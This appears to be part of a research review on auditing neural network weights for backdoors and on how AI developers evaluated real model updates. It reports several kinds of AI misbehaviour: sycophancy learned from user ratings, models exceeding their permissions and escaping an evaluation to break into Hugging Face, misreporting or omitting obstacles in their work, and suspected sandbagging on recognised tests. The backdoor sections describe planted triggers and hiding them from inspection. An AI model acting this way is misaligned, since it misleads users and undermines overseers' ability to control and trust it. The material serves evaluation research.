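The attention statistic was the best detector for one kind of backdoor and no better than chance for two others. The oracle was more consistent, which is useful when an auditor doesn't know what to expect.

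Most of Qwen's training labels did not come from behaviour. The researchers knew which networks had dead neurons, for example, because they had set those weights to zero. This makes the oracle the best candidate for a method that interprets weights independently, but its answers describe numerical peculiarities. A person still has to know that backdoors tend to cause them, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle detects correlates of a backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered the overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73, so the detector's success did not come from an ability to calculate what a network does.

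The networks are also tiny. Feeding in every row becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and Qwen3-8B has thousands of times as many.

### Giving the weights to a general-purpose model

All these methods involve special training or a set of references. Some researchers have instead pasted a network's weights into a prompt and asked a leading language model what they do. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra could tell which game a small network had learned to play, and repaired a network that controlled a simulated car. But it couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two copies of a 270-million-weight language model had learned to agree with its users.

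Nusrat and Nusrat tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Most of the networks had only 433 weights and eight inputs, and routed each request to either automated planning or a physicist. The researchers planted flaws through the training data. Some networks failed to apply one of their four rules, some used a threshold that was wrong by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and some had a hidden trigger. Opus received the written rules, the meaning of each input and the weights, but had no tools and could not run the network.

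It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold. It also repaired all 16, typically by changing three weights. In 14 cases, the repair introduced no new errors on about 420,000 test requests. Some repairs used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the network then sent every request to automated planning.

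These flaws were easy to locate. One rule requires a physicist if the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the lowest dose achievable for that patient. If d is the shortfall in gray, a hidden unit can detect it by computing ReLU(w·d/10 + b), which switches on at

d = −10b / w

With w = 2 and b = −0.54, the unit switches on at 2.7 gray, although it should respond to any shortfall. In the three networks with the wrong threshold, the first such unit switched on between 2.5 and 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 gray or less in the others. This calculation found the shifted thresholds without a language model, and another simple statistic found the ignored rules. Opus's advantage was that nobody had told it which kind of flaw to look for.

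It was much less reliable when no single unit contained such a clue, finding only one of the three triggers. Of five networks without a planted flaw, it cleared two unaided and a third only when forced to answer. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical use, since an auditor has to be able to say that a network is safe. They also note that cryptographic methods can hide a trigger from any efficient inspection of the weights, so a clean audit wouldn't rule one out.

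Testing was also usually much faster than reading the weights. With up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights, Opus found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes. The rules were exact enough to write as code, so a program could compare all 21 main networks with them in 0.4 seconds, which separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. Reading the weights was more useful for making a small repair than for finding the fault.

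### Where the names come from

Opus was given the meaning of every input to the clinical networks. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) withheld nearly all such information. He gave Opus the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and asked what the classifiers had learned to recognise. Opus again had no tools, and Ahmed ran most of the tests only once.

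Opus was good at local calculations. It used a set of running averages to work out that one network had stopped training after three steps. These averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, so after three steps 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the starting value remains.

Opus was much worse at identifying what the pictures showed. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, but gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for an animal classifier. One of that network's outputs responded to a green feature, and Opus labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees".

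In the most revealing test, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which left its accuracy unchanged. He moved the four vehicle classes from their usual outputs, 0, 1, 8 and 9, to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found that these four outputs belonged together, so it was reading the weights. But it assumed that the classes were in their usual order. It named the wrong class for every pair of outputs it interpreted, and described three of the vehicles as four-legged animals.

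Opus might have done better with code or the ability to run the network. Ahmed notes that following 125,000 weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader. A reader who could follow every calculation from the pixels onwards might recognise that an output responds to wheels or wings, wherever that output is in the list. She would then have worked out how the network behaves on pictures, but would still need to know what a car looks like to name the output. Opus pointed out a similar gap when it read a CIFAR-10 network with the classes in their usual order. It wrote that the weights showed which outputs formed a pair, but that it could tell the cat from the dog only because it remembered that order.

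## How have developers judged real updates, and what did they miss?

Researchers have mostly tested methods for reading weights and activations on models prepared for the purpose. Developers' published accounts of how they decide whether to release an update instead describe test scores, the reactions of a small group of users, and the impressions of staff who have talked to the model. OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail because it went wrong.

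### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024 to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

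The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model learning to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without giving better answers.

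Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but testing them separately could miss the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.2 points. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores 0.1 higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher and training starts to make flattery more likely.

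OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and doesn't report retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) had called that post "relatively thin", and compared the longer explanation to a good report on a service outage.

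### Good scores and a feeling that something was off

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and some high-stakes topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
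| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

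OpenAI released the update despite a vague doubt about it, because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update on thumbs-up ratings and the trial used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

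The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

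OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little information. It promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

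The new tests should catch a repeat of the same fault. Giving more weight to the testers' impressions could catch faults that nobody has identified yet, but it could also raise false alarms, because people may find any new version slightly odd. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from this one case how reliable those doubts are. An open-ended comparison of replies from the two versions, which OpenAI doesn't mention in either of its accounts, might have turned the testers' feeling into a specific claim that OpenAI could test.

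### The Astra release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. The update was due in October for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped it after internal tests.

The best-supported part of the story is a statement to the newspaper by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

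The other details come from the newspaper's report and articles that relay it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. These articles don't give the scores, so readers can't tell how often the model failed.

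OpenAI had suitable tests by then. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the earlier model, includes tests of whether a model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about code, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The two unnamed evaluations may be among these.

The same update can look like an improvement or a regression depending on who tests it and how. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6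 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. This improvement is closely related to the model's faults, because an agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits its user set on purpose. A test that scored only finished work would have counted the change as a gain. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression.

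Some coverage links the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. But according to Mint, OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

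### What came next

OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

The problem with honest reporting persisted to some degree in the new model. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the model's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which presumably covers this. OpenAI had also noticed that the models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and it adjusted which requests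 they refuse.

OpenAI thus shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. The quoted summary compares it only with GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI released it because the fault had shrunk or because other considerations outweighed the fault.

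The summary also states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from every test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own high-level tests of biological knowledge found a slight decline since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but other differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

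### Different answers from the same weights

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix changed how ChatGPT behaved without changing its weights. This can also happen by accident. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs and attributes the problem to such bugs alone, which implies that the weights had not changed.

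**Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for very long inputs. A routine change to how the system divided requests among servers increased this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

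**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

When Claude picks its next token, it considers only the most likely ones, usually up to a total probability of 99% or 99.9%. The software calculated these probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) carried out some of the steps in float32. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could be dropped altogether. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed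 the workaround, which exposed a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Losing the top token can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 5%, with the other 5% spread over many words. If "Paris" drops out, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the probability of "Lyon" becomes 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. A reviewer who compared the weights from before and after would find no difference.

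The behaviour that a user sees therefore depends on more than the function P that the weights determine. If a service has several groups of servers, and a share r_s of requests goes to group s, then

P_served(y | x) = Σ_s r_s · P_s(y | x)

where P_s depends on the weights in that group, the system prompt, the sampling settings (such as temperature) and the precision of the arithmetic. A change to any of these, or to the shares themselves, can change the answers. Even the repair could do so. Anthropic warned that its switch to an exact method might slightly change which tokens the models consider, and that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

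### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks didn't detect the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The last bug was also erratic. It affected only some models, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on how many requests the server was processing together, which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and whether debugging tools were on.

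Rare faults are hard to see in a test score even if they do serious damage. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test will reach it. Even if all eight answers go from right to wrong, the score falls by only 0.8 points. Restarting a server with identical weights can change about as many answers, as the earlier comparison of compressed models showed. A test run on a separate system without the faulty routing would not detect the fault at all. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

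Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't reported. The reports they did receive described different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but at first no one connected them to that day's routing change.

### Which evidence came first

People who used the models noticed the GPT-4o and Claude problems before any test detected them. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the release, but the company overruled them because of the good results in the user trial. Claude's users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the first publicly known evidence came from internal tests, and it outweighed the model's gains in persistence and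 a planned launch.

The tests for Astra seem to have worked because OpenAI already knew what to look for. It had built its test of permitted targets after the Hugging Face break-in. Likewise, it added sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o rollback, and Anthropic began checking for unexpected characters after its servers produced Thai. Each test is now good at detecting the kind of incident that led to it.

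These three cases are not a fair sample of updates, because developers rarely write publicly about updates that passed their tests and caused no trouble, or about complaints that turned out to be unfounded. The cases show that users' reports can reveal real faults, but not how often such reports are right.

None of the accounts describes evidence from weights or activations. A weight diff would not have revealed Anthropic's faults, because it would have been empty. Comparing activations might have given an early warning of GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody has published such a test of the April update.

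### Testing a service from outside

Most users cannot see a service's weights or server settings, but they can check whether its behavior has changed. A tester sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, and repeats the process at a later date. She then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. If the model's weights are public, she can also run it herself and compare its replies with the service's.

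She needs a measure of how far apart the two sets are. One option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent old replies to the same prompt, y and y′ are two new ones, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token. If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the three terms cancel.

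Suppose the prompt has a yes-or-no answer, and k is 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. The old version answers "yes" 90% of the time and the new version 60%. Two old replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18.

Because the number of replies is limited, the estimate will differ from zero by chance even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, the tester mixes the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. If she does this 999 times and only 12 of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1.3%.

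Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. A difference in precision or settings can also change the distribution, so the result doesn't imply that those 11 services were worse or that their owners had altered the weights.

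The test is much weaker against faults that affect few requests. If a share r of requests goes to a faulty server at random, and the rest get the normal service, the formula gives

MMD²(normal, mixture) = r² · MMD²(normal, faulty)

The number of replies needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r², where r is the share of replies affected. At Anthropic's worst hour, with r = 0.16, a tester would have needed about 39 times as many replies as for a fault that affected every reply. At 0.8%, she would have needed more than 15,000 times as many. Searching for a specific symptom takes far fewer replies. If every misrouted reply had contained an obvious symptom, such as a Thai word, then by the 3/n rule a tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one in about 375 requests, even at 0.8%. Both calculations assume that each request is routed independently. Anthropic's system tended to keep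 a user on the same server, so one tester might have seen the fault constantly and another not at all.

A service can change at any time, so it has to be tested repeatedly, which can be expensive. A test that collects ten 50-token replies to each of 25 prompts produces 12,500 tokens of output. At $10 per million tokens, that costs about 13 cents, but running the test every hour for a year costs about $1,100 for each model and provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) proposes a cheaper method for services that provide log-probabilities. It requests a single token each time and tests whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. The paper reports that this method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Such a sensitive test will also detect many changes that no user would care about.

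A positive result from any of these tests shows that the replies have changed, but the tester has to read them to find out how, and may never learn why. Someone monitoring ChatGPT this way in April 2025 could have detected the new version on Friday, the altered system prompt on Sunday night and the rollback over the next two days, but could not have told from the statistic which of these changes had replaced the weights.
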